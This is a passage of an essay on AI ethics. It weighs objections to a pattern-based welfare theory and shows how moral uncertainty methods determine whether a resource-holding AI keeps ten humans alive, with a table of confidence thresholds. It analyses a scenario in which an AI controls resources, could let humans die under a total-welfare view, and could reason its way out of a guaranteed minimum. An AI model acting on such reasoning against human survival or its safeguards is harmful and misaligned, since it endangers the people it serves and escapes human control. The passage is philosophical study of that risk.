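Adelstein also objects to how the theory handles numbers. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of −50, and the agent can add ten more at −40. If the newcomers take half of the credit for a fifth of the community's pattern, the score rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1. Adding ten miserable people therefore counts as an improvement, because they are slightly less miserable than the others. Adelstein compares this to the problems of the average view. He also argues that making a million copies of someone being tortured would barely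 matter under the theory, because the copies would divide the original's credit among themselves, whereas a pure sum would count a million further disasters.

Adelstein's most important objection for judging hostility is about motive. Hendrycks holds that a parent has reason to save a child because the child carries part of the parent's pattern. Adelstein replies that we should help our families for their sake, not because they are in some sense us. A companion AI that protected Dora only as a part of itself would be devoted to her and far safer for her than a maximiser. But it wouldn't be benevolent toward her, because it wouldn't want her to do well for her own sake. Hendrycks doesn't regard this as a defect, since he thinks love is an enlarged concern for oneself.

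### Doubt about ethics

An AI can be unsure whether any of these objectives is right. A maximiser that doubts whether digital minds can feel will still go ahead if the expected gain is large enough. The ten humans could be spared if the AI doubts whether it should maximise at all, depending on how it handles disagreement between moral theories.

Suppose an AI divides its confidence between the total view and a rival theory on which the ten humans must be kept alive. It could follow whichever theory it thinks is more likely. Or it could score each option under each theory as a fraction of the best possible result, then weight the scores by its confidence in each theory. On the total view, saving the humans scores 0.992 with 1,000 units of resources and 0.6 with 20. On the rival theory, saving them scores 1 and letting them die scores 0. The AI could also divide the resources between the theories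 in proportion to its confidence in each, or compare the theories in a common unit, such as by treating each death as a loss of 1,000 units of welfare on the rival theory.

| How the AI handles its doubt | Confidence in the rival theory needed to save all ten, with 1,000 units | With 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier theory | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Score options as shares of the best result | About 0.8% | About 29% |
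| Divide the resources between the theories | 1% | 50% |
| Compare losses in a common unit | About 4% | About 4% |

Scoring options as shares of the best result, or dividing the resources, supports a compromise like Shulman and Bostrom's, in which humans keep a small part of a very large total. When resources are plentiful, even a little doubt about the total view is enough to save everyone under these methods. A defender of the total view could object that a loss of 400 units is equally bad however much welfare remains, so both methods give it too little weight when the total is large. Comparing losses in a common unit avoids this objection, but the result depends on how bad a death is under the rival theory, and the two theories may have no agreed scale.

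An AI might also lose its doubt by reflecting on ethics. If it became 99.9 per cent confident in the total view, its remaining doubt would be too small for any method in the table to save all ten humans. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Adelstein's proposal to hand over control relies on reflective AIs being more likely than humans to get such questions right, but the answers they reached would matter a great deal to the ten humans. A guaranteed minimum does not depend on the AI's confidence in any theory, so it would still protect them unless the AI reasoned that it should abandon the guarantee.
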